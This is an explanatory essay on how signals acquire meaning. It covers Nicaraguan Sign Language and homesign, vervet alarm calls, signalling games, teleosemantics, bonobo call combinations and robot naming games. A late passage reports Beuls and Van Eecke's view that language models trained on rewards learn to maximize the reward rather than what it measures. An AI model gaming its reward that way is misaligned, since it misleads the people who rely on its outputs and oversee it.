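Nativists hold that children are born with capacities that give language its basic structure. Senghas and colleagues apply this view to Nicaragua, proposing that children tend to break an experience into parts and put the parts in sequence. They also cite as evidence children learning American Sign Language, who at first split up complex signs that adults make in a single movement. They acknowledge that these tendencies could have evolved because children who had them were better at learning languages.

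The rival view is that structure comes mainly from repeated learning and use. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes a cycle in which forms spread if they are easy to learn, easy to produce or useful for communication, and die out otherwise. Learners still need some bias for this to work, but Kirby argues that it can be weak and need not be specific to language. A general preference for simplicity may be enough.

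His argument relies on a model in which a learner hears some sentences, *d*, and considers how probable each possible grammar, *h*, is in the light of them:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

The first term on the right is the probability of those sentences under the grammar. The second is the probability the learner gave the grammar before hearing any sentences, which represents the inborn bias. Suppose a learner gives a regular grammar a prior probability of 51 percent and an irregular one 49 percent, and the few sentences she hears fit both equally well. If she adopts the more probable grammar, she will choose the regular one every time, as she would with a prior of 90 percent. Over many generations, nearly everyone can end up with a regular language, however weak the bias. The less each learner hears, the more often the bias determines her choice, so scarce input makes languages more regular.

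If this is right, a feature found in every language doesn't have to reflect a strong inborn rule. But a weak bias stays weak if learners choose each grammar in proportion to its probability, instead of always choosing the most probable one.

Kirby also describes an experiment in which hearing adults who knew no sign language used gestures to describe a ball moving in various manners along various paths. They almost always expressed manner and path at once, as the hearing Nicaraguans had. Other adults then learned these gestures and passed them on, and in some chains of learners, manner and path became separate gestures in sequence. This weakens the claim that only children can make the change. But the adults already spoke a language, which may have led them to think of manner and path as separate.

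Homesign is harder for the rival view to explain, since nobody passes a homesign system on to a new learner, and the mothers' poor understanding of it suggests that communication doesn't create its structure. Kirby treats homesign as an earlier stage of improvisation that interaction and repeated learning then build on. That is reasonable, but the ordering patterns shared by Turkish and American homesigners still have to be explained by something the children bring. The Nicaraguan evidence fits a combination of the two views better than either alone. Individual children bring some structure to their gestures, and a community that keeps teaching its signs to newcomers makes the system far more regular.

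Both views explain grammar better than they explain how signs come to refer to things. The sign for rolling already meant rolling before anyone separated it from the sign for descending. In the laboratory, the experimenters supplied the pictures and attached the first labels to them. Repeated learning can then change what a word covers, as when "tuge" spread to everything that moved horizontally, but the word already had a referent. In Nicaragua, the children connected signs to their referents themselves, by pointing, imitating what they saw and finding out whether others understood.

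A nativist could add that children are born ready to form certain concepts. APS's *The Self-Taught Vocabulary of Homesigning Deaf Children Supports Universal Constraints on Language* reports that young homesigners describe the use of tools such as knives and paintbrushes in broadly the same way as adult speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese. This readiness would explain the similarity, but so would the fact that people everywhere hold knives and cut things with them.

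### Exact number and false belief

Homesigners find some meanings much harder to express than others. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011) tested four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had paid jobs and could tell which of two banknotes was worth more. The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things there were when they retold short animated stories, but not always the right number of fingers. For example, one held up nine fingers for ten sheep.

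The homesigners always held up the right number of fingers for cards showing one, two or three objects. With more than three objects and unlimited time, they were right on 44 percent of trials, though their answers were usually close. When they had to match the number of objects or knocks, they got 33 percent of the larger numbers right. Four unschooled hearing Nicaraguans got 91 percent and two deaf signers of American Sign Language got 94 percent, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling explains the difference. Unlike the homesigners, both of these groups counted. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* points out that the homesigners had more trouble even with small numbers when the objects were out of sight or when they had to reproduce a series of knocks.

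The homesigners did grasp that a set has an exact number. In another task, the experimenter put objects in a box and held up fingers to show how many there were. If she only stirred them, or took one out and put it back, the homesigners repeated her gesture on 97 percent of trials. If she removed one or doubled them, the homesigners never repeated her gesture and nearly always changed it in the right direction. They seem to have understood that the number had changed but to have lacked a reliable way to find or express the new one. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that the homesigners, despite living among people who count, lacked a counting routine, in which each number has a fixed sign and the next sign means exactly one more.

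Watching other people may also not be enough to learn that they can hold false beliefs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested whether four adult homesigners could predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do. Each participant saw plates with one, two and four biscuits, chose the plate of four and discovered that those biscuits were ceramic. The participant then had to predict, for a small reward, which plate a newcomer would choose. The right answer was the plate of four, because the newcomer didn't know about the trick. A second test used a matchbox with a key inside. A newcomer would match it with a candle or cigarettes, whereas someone who knew its contents would match it with a lock.

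None of the homesigners passed either test. Of the six first-cohort signers, three passed the biscuit test and one passed the matchbox test. Of the eight unschooled Spanish speakers, four passed the biscuit test and three passed the matchbox test. The homesigners understood the procedure, since they consistently predicted what a person who knew the truth would choose. They could also say what another person saw from across a table, and they knew that a photograph of a toy duck would still show the duck after a truck had replaced the toy. They had trouble only when they had to consider someone else's false belief.

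The evidence is weaker than it is for number. With only four homesigners, the difference between none passing and half passing could be due to chance. Half or more of the Spanish speakers also failed each test, despite having had a full language from birth. In addition, the experimenters could hear, and Gagne and Coppola acknowledge that deaf people may assume a hearing person already knows about the trick, because in their experience hearing people often know things that they don't.

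Gagne and Coppola also describe earlier research in which first-cohort signers used fewer verbs for mental states than the second cohort and passed false-belief tests less often. The first cohort's results improved over two years as its members saw such verbs more often. But five of the six first-cohort signers in the 2017 study had taken the same kind of test ten years earlier and had not improved, so time and company alone were not enough to raise their scores. If Gleitman is right that children learn verbs like "know" and "think" largely from the sentences around them, the first cohort was at a particular disadvantage, because nobody used such sentences in a language they could understand when they were children.

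## Monkey alarm calls and the evolution of signals with meaning

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They did not work out these calls by pointing, imitating and trying to be understood, as the deaf children in Managua did with their signs. The monkeys also have no existing language to learn from, so their calls help to show how much meaning evolution can give a signal without teaching or agreement.

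### The vervet playback experiments

Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler studied three groups of vervets in Amboseli National Park, Kenya, for 14 months (*Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, 1980). The leopard alarm is a series of short tonal calls, the eagle alarm a low staccato grunt and the snake alarm a high-pitched "chutter". Each call tends to produce a response that suits the way the predator hunts. A monkey on the ground is safest in a tree if the predator is a leopard, and in a dense bush if it is a diving eagle. A python is a threat mainly to a monkey that hasn't noticed it.

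Monkeys that run after hearing an alarm may have seen the predator themselves. To rule this out, Seyfarth and his colleagues ran 88 trials in which they played recorded alarms from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was around, and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. For monkeys on the ground, the table gives the number of trials in which at least one monkey spent longer on a response after the call than before it.

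| Alarm played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The responses were far from automatic. In more than half of the leopard trials, no monkey climbed a tree. But the calls clearly had different effects, even when the researchers varied their length and made them equally loud, so the monkeys were not just reacting to how excited the caller sounded. Their responses also depended on where they were. Eagle alarms made monkeys in a tree run out of it in 5 of 17 trials, which leopard and snake alarms never did.

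Adults gave eagle alarms mostly to martial eagles, whereas infants gave them to many kinds of bird and even to falling leaves. But infants gave leopard alarms mainly to mammals on the ground, and snake alarms to snakes and other long, thin things, so their calls weren't random. Infants seem to start with broad categories and narrow them with experience, much as a child must learn that "dog" doesn't include cows.

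### Doubts about whether the calls refer

Many researchers interpreted the vervets' calls as something like words. Others preferred the more cautious term "functional reference". A call has functional reference if animals make it in response to a specific kind of thing and listeners react to the call as they would to the thing itself, whatever is going on in the caller's mind.

Later research suggested that even this description was too simple. In *Vervets revisited* (2015), Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, including Cheney and Seyfarth, measured the calls' acoustic features. A statistical procedure matched 98.7 percent of female alarm calls to the right type of predator. But vervets make similar sounds when they fight, and accuracy fell to 71.4 percent when the researchers included those calls. Leopard alarms remained distinct, while some calls from fights were hard to tell from eagle or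 snake alarms.

Listeners may use context to interpret an ambiguous call. Male vervets in South Africa bark at ground predators and also during fights between groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played a bark to eight females, once while other members of their group were fighting their neighbours and once when all was quiet. During the fight, the females looked towards the speaker for less time and were less vigilant, presumably because they attributed the bark to the fight. None of them ran for a tree in either condition, so the test shows a difference in interest more than in escape. Relying on context can be dangerous. During another fight, monkeys barked at a jackal that was stalking a group member some way off. Those not involved in the fight hardly reacted, and the jackal's target escaped up a tree at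 the last moment.

The meaning of words can depend on context, as it does for the calls. "Fire!" means one thing in a theatre and another on a rifle range. A more important difference between calls and words is how monkeys come to produce their calls. *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now* (Fischer, 2020) describes an experiment with West African green monkeys, whose last common ancestor with vervets lived about 2.1 million years ago. Researchers had never heard these monkeys give alarm calls to birds of prey. When they flew a drone overhead, the monkeys produced calls very like the vervets' eagle alarm, and some ran for cover. No monkey could have taught them what to call a drone, so the sound of the call and its link to threats from the air both seem to be largely innate. Monkeys learn far more about what sounds mean than about how to produce calls. After seeing the drone, they scanned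 the sky when they heard a recording of it.

Fischer concludes that the calls have what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, as when smoke means fire. Listeners learn that one thing tends to accompany another, without any convention connecting them. *From emotional signals to symbols* finds no evidence that callers intend to raise the alarm rather than express fear or anger. Studies of listeners give more support to the idea that calls refer to things. In *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, alarm calls evoked representations of an object as well as an emotion, though in only one bonobo. *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys* reports that these monkeys also respond to recorded alarms in ways that suit the danger. But Snowdon's 2020 review noted that researchers had found clear predator-specific alarms in only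 a few other species.

The vervets' calls connect sounds with events in the world, and listeners use that connection, but the caller need not be trying to inform anyone. The signalling game, a simple mathematical model, shows how such a connection could arise without anyone intending it.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in 1969. Suppose one monkey, the sender, sees either a leopard or an eagle, each equally likely, and makes one of two sounds, A or B. Another monkey, the receiver, hears the sound but can't see the predator, and either climbs a tree or hides in a bush. Both monkeys get the same payoff.

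| What the sender sees | Receiver climbs | Receiver hides |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 1 | 0 |
| Eagle | 0 | 1 |

Neither sound means anything at first. The monkeys always succeed if the sender uses A for leopards and B for eagles while the receiver climbs on hearing A and hides on hearing B. They do equally well if both monkeys swap the sounds. Lewis called these perfect codes signalling systems. Nothing in the game favours one over the other, so the choice between them is conventional.

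Lewis assumed rational players who know a lot about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that trial and error is enough to establish signals. In the model in *Signals* (Skyrms 2008), the sender has one urn for leopards and another for eagles, each starting with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has an urn for each sound, starting with one ball marked "climb" and one marked "hide". Each monkey draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates, and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn, and otherwise the urns stay the same.

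At the start they succeed half the time. Suppose a leopard appears, the sender draws A, and the receiver climbs. The sender's leopard urn now contains two A balls and one B, and the receiver's urn for A contains two "climb" balls and one "hide". The sender will therefore use A for the next leopard with probability 2/3, and the receiver will climb on hearing A with the same probability.

This success also affects what will work for eagles. The receiver now hides with probability 1/3 on hearing A, but still with probability 1/2 on hearing B. B has become the better sound for an eagle, although it hasn't yet earned either monkey anything. Suppose an eagle then appears, the sender draws B and the receiver hides. Each adds a ball, and their chance of success with either predator becomes:

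(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, or about 56 percent

The first term is the chance that both follow the emerging code, and the second is the chance that both depart from it and still succeed. Each success makes similar successes more likely. If the early successes had happened to use the sounds the other way round, they would have pushed the monkeys towards the other code. Skyrms cites a proof that the monkeys in this game reach one of the two perfect codes with probability one.

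Natural selection can do the same in animals that learn nothing. Suppose that senders inherit one of the two codes and receivers inherit one of the two matching ways of responding. A strategy's share of the population, *p*, changes according to how its payoff, *U*, compares with the average, *Ū*:

rate of change of *p* = *p* × (*U* − *Ū*)

If 60 percent of receivers climb on hearing A and hide on hearing B, and the rest do the opposite, senders who use A for leopards and B for eagles succeed 60 percent of the time, and senders with the opposite code succeed 40 percent of the time. If half the senders use each code, the average is 50 percent, and the share using the better code grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. As it grows, receivers who respond to that code also do better, so both populations move towards it. If the two predators are equally common, selection leads to a perfect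 code from almost any starting point, even when some senders always make the same sound and some receivers ignore what they hear.

### The information in a signal

A signal carries information about a state of the world if it changes the probability of that state. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, give Skyrms's measure of the change for a state *S* and a signal *M*:

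information in bits = log₂ [P(*S* | *M*) / P(*S*)]

Before any call, the probability of a leopard is 1/2. Under a perfect code, A raises it to 1, so A carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit in favour of a leopard. After the two successes described above, A raises it only to 2/3, so A carries log₂ (4/3), or 0.42 bits, in favour of a leopard and log₂ (2/3), or −0.58 bits, for an eagle. Weighting these by the new probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 gives an average of 0.08 bits. The average information in A therefore grows from 0 to 0.08 bits after two successes, and eventually to 1 bit.

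Selection doesn't always produce such a good code. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms considers two states, one of which occurs 90 percent of the time. A receiver who ignores signals and always does what suits the common state succeeds 90 percent of the time. Suppose all receivers do this, while half the senders always make one sound and half always make the other. A mutant receiver who pays attention to the sounds will succeed only half the time, so selection removes it. Skyrms calls this arrangement pooling, because each sender makes the same sound in both states.

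With three equally likely states and three signals, senders can come to use one signal for two of the states and the other two signals interchangeably for the third. Receivers who get the shared signal then have to guess which of its two states has occurred. A mutant sender who used one of the other signals to separate these two states would fail, because receivers already take that signal to mean the third state. In one set of simulations, about 4.7 percent of runs ended in this pattern, called partial pooling.

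| States | Code | Successes | Average information per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, equally likely | Perfect | 100% | 1 bit |
| Two, 90% and 10% | Perfect | 100% | 0.47 bits |
| Two, 90% and 10% | Pooling | 90% | 0 bits |
| Three, equally likely | Perfect | 100% | 1.58 bits |
| Three, equally likely | Partial pooling | 67% | 0.92 bits |

Alarm calls can still evolve when predators are rare because, as Skyrms points out, high stakes can make up for rarity. If an eagle is present a tenth of the time and escaping it is worth nine times as much as feeding undisturbed, the two states matter equally on average, and selection works as if they were equally common. A little random mutation also helps. It guarantees a perfect code in the two-state game unless one state has a probability above about 0.78. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*,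 proves that one simple learning rule always reaches an optimal code, however many states there are and however unequal their probabilities, provided there are as many signals as states.

The model explains how a sound can acquire a use, but it assumes that the sender can already tell leopards from eagles, that the receiver can already climb and hide, and that both benefit from the same outcome. Perception and action therefore provide much of the grounding before any signal exists.

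Information is also different from meaning. Shea and colleagues imagine a sender whose signals perfectly match the states and a receiver who always does the worst possible thing in response. Signal A still carries one bit about leopards, but it is useless as a warning. They argue that a signal also has functional content, which depends on the states in which responding to it benefits both sender and receiver.

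### Millikan's theory and the false alarm

The philosopher Ruth Millikan had already built a version of teleosemantics around this idea. Teleosemantics ties a signal's meaning to what selection favoured it for. In Millikan's version, the producer of a signal and its consumer, the animal or mechanism that responds to it, have evolved or learned to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains the theory with beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn others. Nearby beavers dive for cover, which helped their ancestors survive when danger was close and otherwise wasted energy. The splash therefore means that there is danger at that place and time, because selection preserved the diving response for the benefit it gave when this was true.

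Suppose an infant vervet gives the eagle alarm at a pigeon, and the adults look up. If a signal meant whatever caused it, the alarm would mean "eagle or pigeon or falling leaf", and no alarm could be false. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Teleosemantics avoids it by basing a signal's meaning on how responding to the signal helped animals survive. Looking up helped vervets survive because it protected them from eagles, not pigeons, so the alarm means "eagle" and the infant's call was false.

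A monkey's eagle alarm would mean "eagle" even if nearly all such alarms were false. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that a needless glance upwards does little harm, whereas missing an eagle can be fatal, so selection may favour monkeys that call at the slightest excuse. Suppose an eagle is near at one moment in a thousand, and 19 alarms in 20 are false. An alarm then raises the probability of an eagle from 0.001 to 0.05. This increase amounts to 5.6 bits in favour of an eagle, though there probably isn't one. Papineau compares the call to sperm, whose function is to fertilize an egg although hardly any do.

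A call may also have helped in more than one kind of danger. Shea and colleagues multiply the probability of each state, given the call, by how much better off the animals are than they would be without signals. Suppose snakes are present for 30 percent of snake alarms and wild dogs for 10 percent, and the benefit is 8 units with a snake and 4 with dogs. The products are 2.4 and 0.4, or 86 and 14 percent of the total, so the call's content is mostly "snake" and partly "wild dog".

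Stegmann (2009), in *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, objects that many animal signals lack the cooperation Millikan's theory requires. For example, a male may exaggerate his quality as a mate to a female who would do better to refuse him. The theory is most convincing for alarm calls and other signals that usually benefit both sender and receiver.

### Several contents that fit one history

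When looking up saved a vervet from an eagle, the eagle was also a large bird of prey and a danger from above. The history of selection therefore fits "eagle", "large bird of prey" and "danger from above" equally well as meanings of the call. It might also seem to fit an instruction such as "look up". Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, it has done much to persuade people that theories of this kind may be doomed.

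In the playback experiments, the eagle alarm made some monkeys run from the ground into bushes and others run out of trees, so the call isn't a command to make one particular movement. The experiments can't distinguish the meaning "eagle" from "danger from above", because the call's history didn't favour one over the other.

The problem also threatens the theory's account of error. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that lead them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. It is hard to say whether the internal magnets were in error without first deciding what they indicate. They were wrong if they indicate oxygen-free mud, but accurate if they indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

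Millikan narrows the choice by asking what the consumer needed. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Food helped its ancestors, not darkness or movement, so the signal from its eye means "frog food". Critics reply that the ancestors also needed the fly to be free of infection and no crow to be nearby, and that nobody would include these conditions in the meaning. Millikan answers that a frog's visual system can't detect such conditions and so can't have the function of signalling them.

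The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined a harder case involving creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some kimu able to detect red and enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that their inner state means "no predators here", although all they notice and want is something red.

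Bergman suggests that teleosemantics should accept that some signals have no fully definite content, much as vague words have no exact boundaries. This seems right for vervets, which have little need to distinguish between eagles and danger from above. It would be much less satisfactory for people, who can talk about a dead eagle or a falling rock and mean different things by "eagle" and "danger from above".

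### Learned symbols

In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued that words differ from alarm calls in how they are connected with one another. He borrowed three terms from the philosopher Charles Peirce. An icon resembles what it stands for, as a portrait does. An index occurs together with what it stands for, as smoke does with fire, and Deacon classed alarm calls as indices. A symbol stands for something by convention, and in Deacon's view it can do so only as part of a system of symbols.

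Deacon's main example was an experiment by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues with two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, who learned to request food and drink by pressing keys with abstract designs. They had to combine a key for giving solid food or pouring liquid with a key for a particular item. At first they learned only individual pairs, and when all the keys were available they produced nonsensical combinations. The researchers then trained them at length on which combinations didn't work. When the chimpanzees later learned a key for a new food or drink, they almost always combined it with the right key. Deacon concluded that they had grasped how the designs related to one another as well as which design went with which food.

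This resembles Harnad's proposal that a few words learned from experience can support others, but Deacon puts more emphasis on the relations between words. The connection to the world still matters. Sherman and Austin learned their system by getting bananas and juice, so their success gives no reason to think that relations among symbols would be enough without contact with things.

Human words also differ from vervet calls because many, such as "telephone", arose too recently for natural selection to have given them a function. To explain their meaning, teleosemantics has to allow other kinds of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals that learning, conditioning or the spread of ideas can give a word or concept its function. Whether training a neural network could do so also depends on whether processes other than natural selection can give functions.

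### Combining signals

Vervets have a handful of alarm calls, whereas a person can combine familiar words to say things nobody has said before. Simple combinations can arise in a signalling game. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Skyrms (2008) describes a game with four states and two senders, each of whom sees only half of the information needed to identify the state. One sends a red or green signal, and the other sends a blue or yellow one. If the states are equally likely, each signal carries one bit, and a receiver who uses both can identify the state, which takes two bits.

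But a receiver can succeed at this by memorizing the right act for each of the four pairs. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) argues that receivers in standard models do just that. If they miss half of a message, they can't use the other half, because "red" has never meant anything to them by itself. The paper then develops models in which receivers learn what the parts mean.

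Evidence from bonobos suggests that combining meaningful calls isn't unique to humans. In *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo vocal system*, Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend (2025) analysed 700 recordings of wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo. For each recording they noted more than 300 features of the situation, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. They adapted the word vectors that linguists use to map the calls and combinations, placing those used in similar situations close together.

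Four types of bonobo call combination had meanings related to those of their parts. The researchers distinguished combinations that simply add two meanings from those in which one part modifies the other. A "tall dancer" is both tall and a dancer, but a "bad dancer" needn't be a bad person. In three of the four bonobo combinations, one call modified the other. In one of these, a bonobo in a tense social situation, such as courtship, gives a peep followed by a whistle. The researchers gloss the peep roughly as "I would like to" and the whistle as "let's stay together".

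These glosses are the researchers' interpretations. Two calls may occur in similar situations because the caller feels the same way in both, and the study didn't include playback experiments to test what listeners understood. There is also no evidence that bonobos can put one combination inside another, as signers in Nicaragua do when they describe how something moved. Still, the findings make it hard to claim that other apes only string calls together.

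### Cooperative intentions

Tomasello considers cooperation a more basic difference than combination. In *Origins of Human Communication* (2008), he argued that language depends on people's willingness to help one another by sharing information, and on their expectation that others will do the same. A 12-month-old who sees an adult looking for a mislaid object will often point to it, despite having no use for it. Captive apes also learn to point, but almost always to get something for themselves.

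Chimpanzees also find it hard to understand helpful pointing. In experiments by Brian Hare and Tomasello, pointing at the container with hidden food did little to help chimpanzees find it. They did better when the person reached for the container as if to take the food, so they could evidently work out what someone wanted from an arm movement. Tomasello argues that they had trouble with pointing because they didn't expect anyone to be telling them something for their benefit. Human infants do expect this, which makes joint attention and intention reading useful for learning words.

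The strongest evidence against a sharp division comes from wild chimpanzees. Catherine Crockford and colleagues (2012) placed model snakes in the path of chimpanzees in Uganda and found that those who noticed a snake called more when their companions hadn't yet seen it or heard an alarm. The callers seem to be informing their companions, but they may simply feel more afraid when a companion is in danger, an explanation that *From emotional signals to symbols* offers for animals that call more when relatives are near. Neither explanation suggests that apes inform one another about as many things as people do.

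Much of what people tell one another isn't urgent. *Social Brain Perspectives on the Social and Evolutionary Neuroscience of Human Language* (Oesch, 2024) cites estimates that gossip takes up nearly 70 percent of conversation time and suggests that language evolved partly to maintain bonds in large groups. Gossip is usually about someone who isn't there, so it needs signals that can refer to what is out of sight.

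Inbal Arnon and colleagues (2025), in *What enables human language?*, argue that language depends on several capacities with separate evolutionary histories, shaped by both biology and culture, so researchers shouldn't look for a single origin. They discuss the ability to learn new vocal sounds, the emergence of linguistic structure, and the social motives for communicating. Other species have some of these capacities without the rest. Songbirds learn complicated songs from adults but don't use them to name things, while vervets warn one another of eagles with a call they don't have to learn.

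## Robots and software agents that learn words by interacting

Researchers can give a robot sensors, a task and a partner, and then see whether its words come to be about anything. The robot has no evolved alarm calls and no childhood among people who talk to it. Researchers also know exactly what they programmed into it, whereas they don't know exactly what a monkey or an infant is born with.

### The Talking Heads experiment

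In 1999 the AI researcher Luc Steels and his colleagues set up pairs of cameras in Antwerp, Paris and Brussels, facing white boards with coloured shapes pasted on them. The cameras could turn and zoom. Software agents travelled between the sites over the internet, each using a camera as a temporary body. The agents started with no words or categories.

*The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) explains how its agents formed categories. An agent picks out the shapes in its camera image and measures each one on several scales from 0 to 1. For example, a triangle might score 0.35 for horizontal position and 0.40 for vertical position, while a rectangle scores 0.70 and 0.85, and both are equally grey. The agent can tell them apart by splitting the horizontal scale at 0.5, which creates a category that English speakers would call "left". Splitting the vertical scale would also work, but splitting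 the greyness scale would not. The agent makes finer splits when it needs them and drops categories that prove useless. In one simulation, an agent that saw only rectangles of the same grey developed no categories for greyness until more varied shapes appeared.

The agents learn words by playing a guessing game in pairs. The speaker chooses a shape, finds a category that fits it but no other shape in view, and says the word linked to that category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "lu". The hearer applies its own category for the word to its own view of the board, and points by turning its camera towards a shape. If the shape is the one the speaker chose, both agents raise the score of the link they used between word and category, and lower the scores of competing links. If not, they lower the score of the link they used, and the speaker points to the right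 shape so that the hearer can guess what the word meant.

Neither agent has access to the other's categories. A speaker may use "lu" for "low" while the hearer takes it to mean "left", and they will understand each other until they meet a shape that is low but not left. In *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, Steels, Kaplan and colleagues describe this happening with "bozopite", which had two competing meanings, large in area and wide. Large shapes are usually wide too, so both meanings persisted until the agents had seen enough shapes that were tall but narrow. The vervets' eagle alarm likewise fits both "eagle" and "danger from above" because the two usually occur together.

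Over four months, the agents played 400,000 games and grew in number to almost 2,000. They created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but only about 100 words came into general use, for concepts such as left, green and large. People could teach words to the agents through a website, so the vocabulary was not entirely the agents' own.

Pointing was crucial. When a camera shifted out of position, the false feedback ruined the agents' communication. In simulations with 20 agents, no shared vocabulary formed while pointing was very unreliable, but a vocabulary that had formed with accurate pointing survived when pointing became unreliable again. Replacing one agent every 100 games also did little harm, but replacing one every ten games made the vocabulary collapse.

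Steels and colleagues found that agents could not create a shared language through cross-situational learning alone, that is, by tracking which words went with which meanings. Nothing leads agents to settle on the same word if they never check whether their words are understood. Cross-situational learning can work for infants because the adults around them already agree on what words mean.

### A naming game with three agents

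Steels used a simpler game to show how agreement arises. In this game, all agents already have the same meanings and can tell one another directly which meaning they had in mind. Suppose they all have the meaning "red" but no word for it. A new word starts with a score of 0.5, and speakers always choose their highest-scoring word. After a success, both agents add 0.1 to the word's score and subtract 0.1 from any rival word for red. After a failure, the speaker subtracts 0.1 from the word's score, and a hearer that didn't know the word stores it.

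| Game | What happens | A's scores | B's scores | C's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents "coba"; B doesn't know it | coba 0.4 | coba 0.5 | None |
| 2 | C invents "pama"; A doesn't know it | coba 0.4, pama 0.5 | coba 0.5 | pama 0.4 |
| 3 | B says "coba"; A understands | coba 0.5, pama 0.4 | coba 0.6 | pama 0.4 |
| 4 | B says "coba"; C doesn't know it | coba 0.5, pama 0.4 | coba 0.5 | coba 0.5, pama 0.4 |
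| 5 | C says "coba"; A understands | coba 0.6, pama 0.3 | coba 0.5 | coba 0.6, pama 0.3 |

After four games all three agents prefer "coba", and every further success widens its lead. Which word won depended on chance. If A had spoken to C in game 3, it would have said "pama", C would have understood, and two of the three agents would then have preferred "pama". As in Lewis's signalling game, neither word is inherently better.

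### Steels's claim to have solved the grounding problem

Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, called a symbol grounded if its user has a method for deciding which things it applies to. By this definition, the robot Shakey used grounded symbols in the early 1970s, since it could obey an instruction to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid. But Steels objected that its programmers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean. He objected similarly to robots that learn from labelled examples, because people choose the examples and take the labels from an existing language. He concluded that only agents that create their own meanings and words would solve the problem.

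He offered a colour-naming experiment as proof that they can. Humanoid robots 60 centimetres tall walked up to a table of colour samples and played the guessing game. Each agent represented a colour category by a typical shade and a region around it, and added a category whenever it couldn't tell the chosen sample from the rest. A population of 20 agents came to succeed almost every time. Their categories also became more alike than those of agents that sorted colours without talking about them, so using words influenced how the agents divided up the colours.

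Ordinary children would not meet Steels's standard, because they learn words from adults instead of inventing them, though the deaf children in Nicaragua would. If a child who learns "red" from a parent has a grounded word, then grounding cannot require inventing the word.

*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* argues that Steels's robots are still the kind of symbol-processing device Searle had in mind. Their programmers decided what would count as success, and a model of how language works need not mean anything, just as "a model of lactation does not produce milk". The paper separates the easy problem of reproducing what meaning enables speakers to do from the hard problem of how physical processes give rise to meaning, which involves the experience of understanding. Steels's work bears only on the easy problem.

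This is a fair division, and the robots did well on the easy problem. They pass Harnad's test for a small set of words, because they can find the right sample when they hear a colour word. But Steels himself held that a feature is meaningful only if it matters, as the colour of a mushroom matters to someone who might eat it. Colour mattered to the robots only because people had programmed them to play a game about it. Steels could reply that infants didn't choose their interests either, since natural selection supplied them. Still, an infant who eats the wrong thing suffers for it, and nothing comparable happens to a robot that loses a guessing game.

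The experiments also cover only a small part of language. *Language and the game of life*, a commentary on the colour research, objects that colours are not typical of categories in general and that language is more than naming. According to *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, the part of the problem most in need of research is the step from symbols connected directly with things to symbols connected with one another. Harnad's learner takes that step when she works out what "zebra" means from "horse" and "stripes".

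### Learning from situated communication

Beuls and Van Eecke attribute several weaknesses of 2024's language models, including invented facts and a need for vast amounts of data, to learning from texts without the situations and intentions behind them. They accept that adding images or rewarding answers people prefer can help, but doubt that any reward can fully replace human communication. Systems learn to maximize the reward itself instead of what it was meant to measure, as shop staff might if their pay depended on how often the door opened. They propose that machines learn as children do, by combining intention reading with pattern finding.

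In their first experiment, ten software agents played a million guessing games about objects described by lists of measurements. In one version the objects were shapes in computer-generated pictures. In others they were wines, described by their chemistry, or credit-card transactions. An agent's concept consists of a typical value μ, a spread σ and a weight for each measurement. The agent compares an object's measurements, *x*, with the concept as follows:

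similarity = sum over all measurements of [share of total weight × e^(−|*x* − μ|/σ)]

One agent's word "zapose" came to depend only on a wine's residual sugar, with a typical value of 12.34 grams per litre and a spread of 1.39. A wine with 12.34 grams has a similarity of 1, one with 13.73 grams has e^(−1), or 0.37, and one with 15.12 grams has 0.14. A hearer chooses the wine with the highest similarity.

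When the agents met new objects after training, they succeeded in more than 99.6 percent of games in all three versions, with about 50 words each. They didn't need to agree completely, since in the credit-card version the hearer would have used the same word as the speaker in only 88 percent of games.

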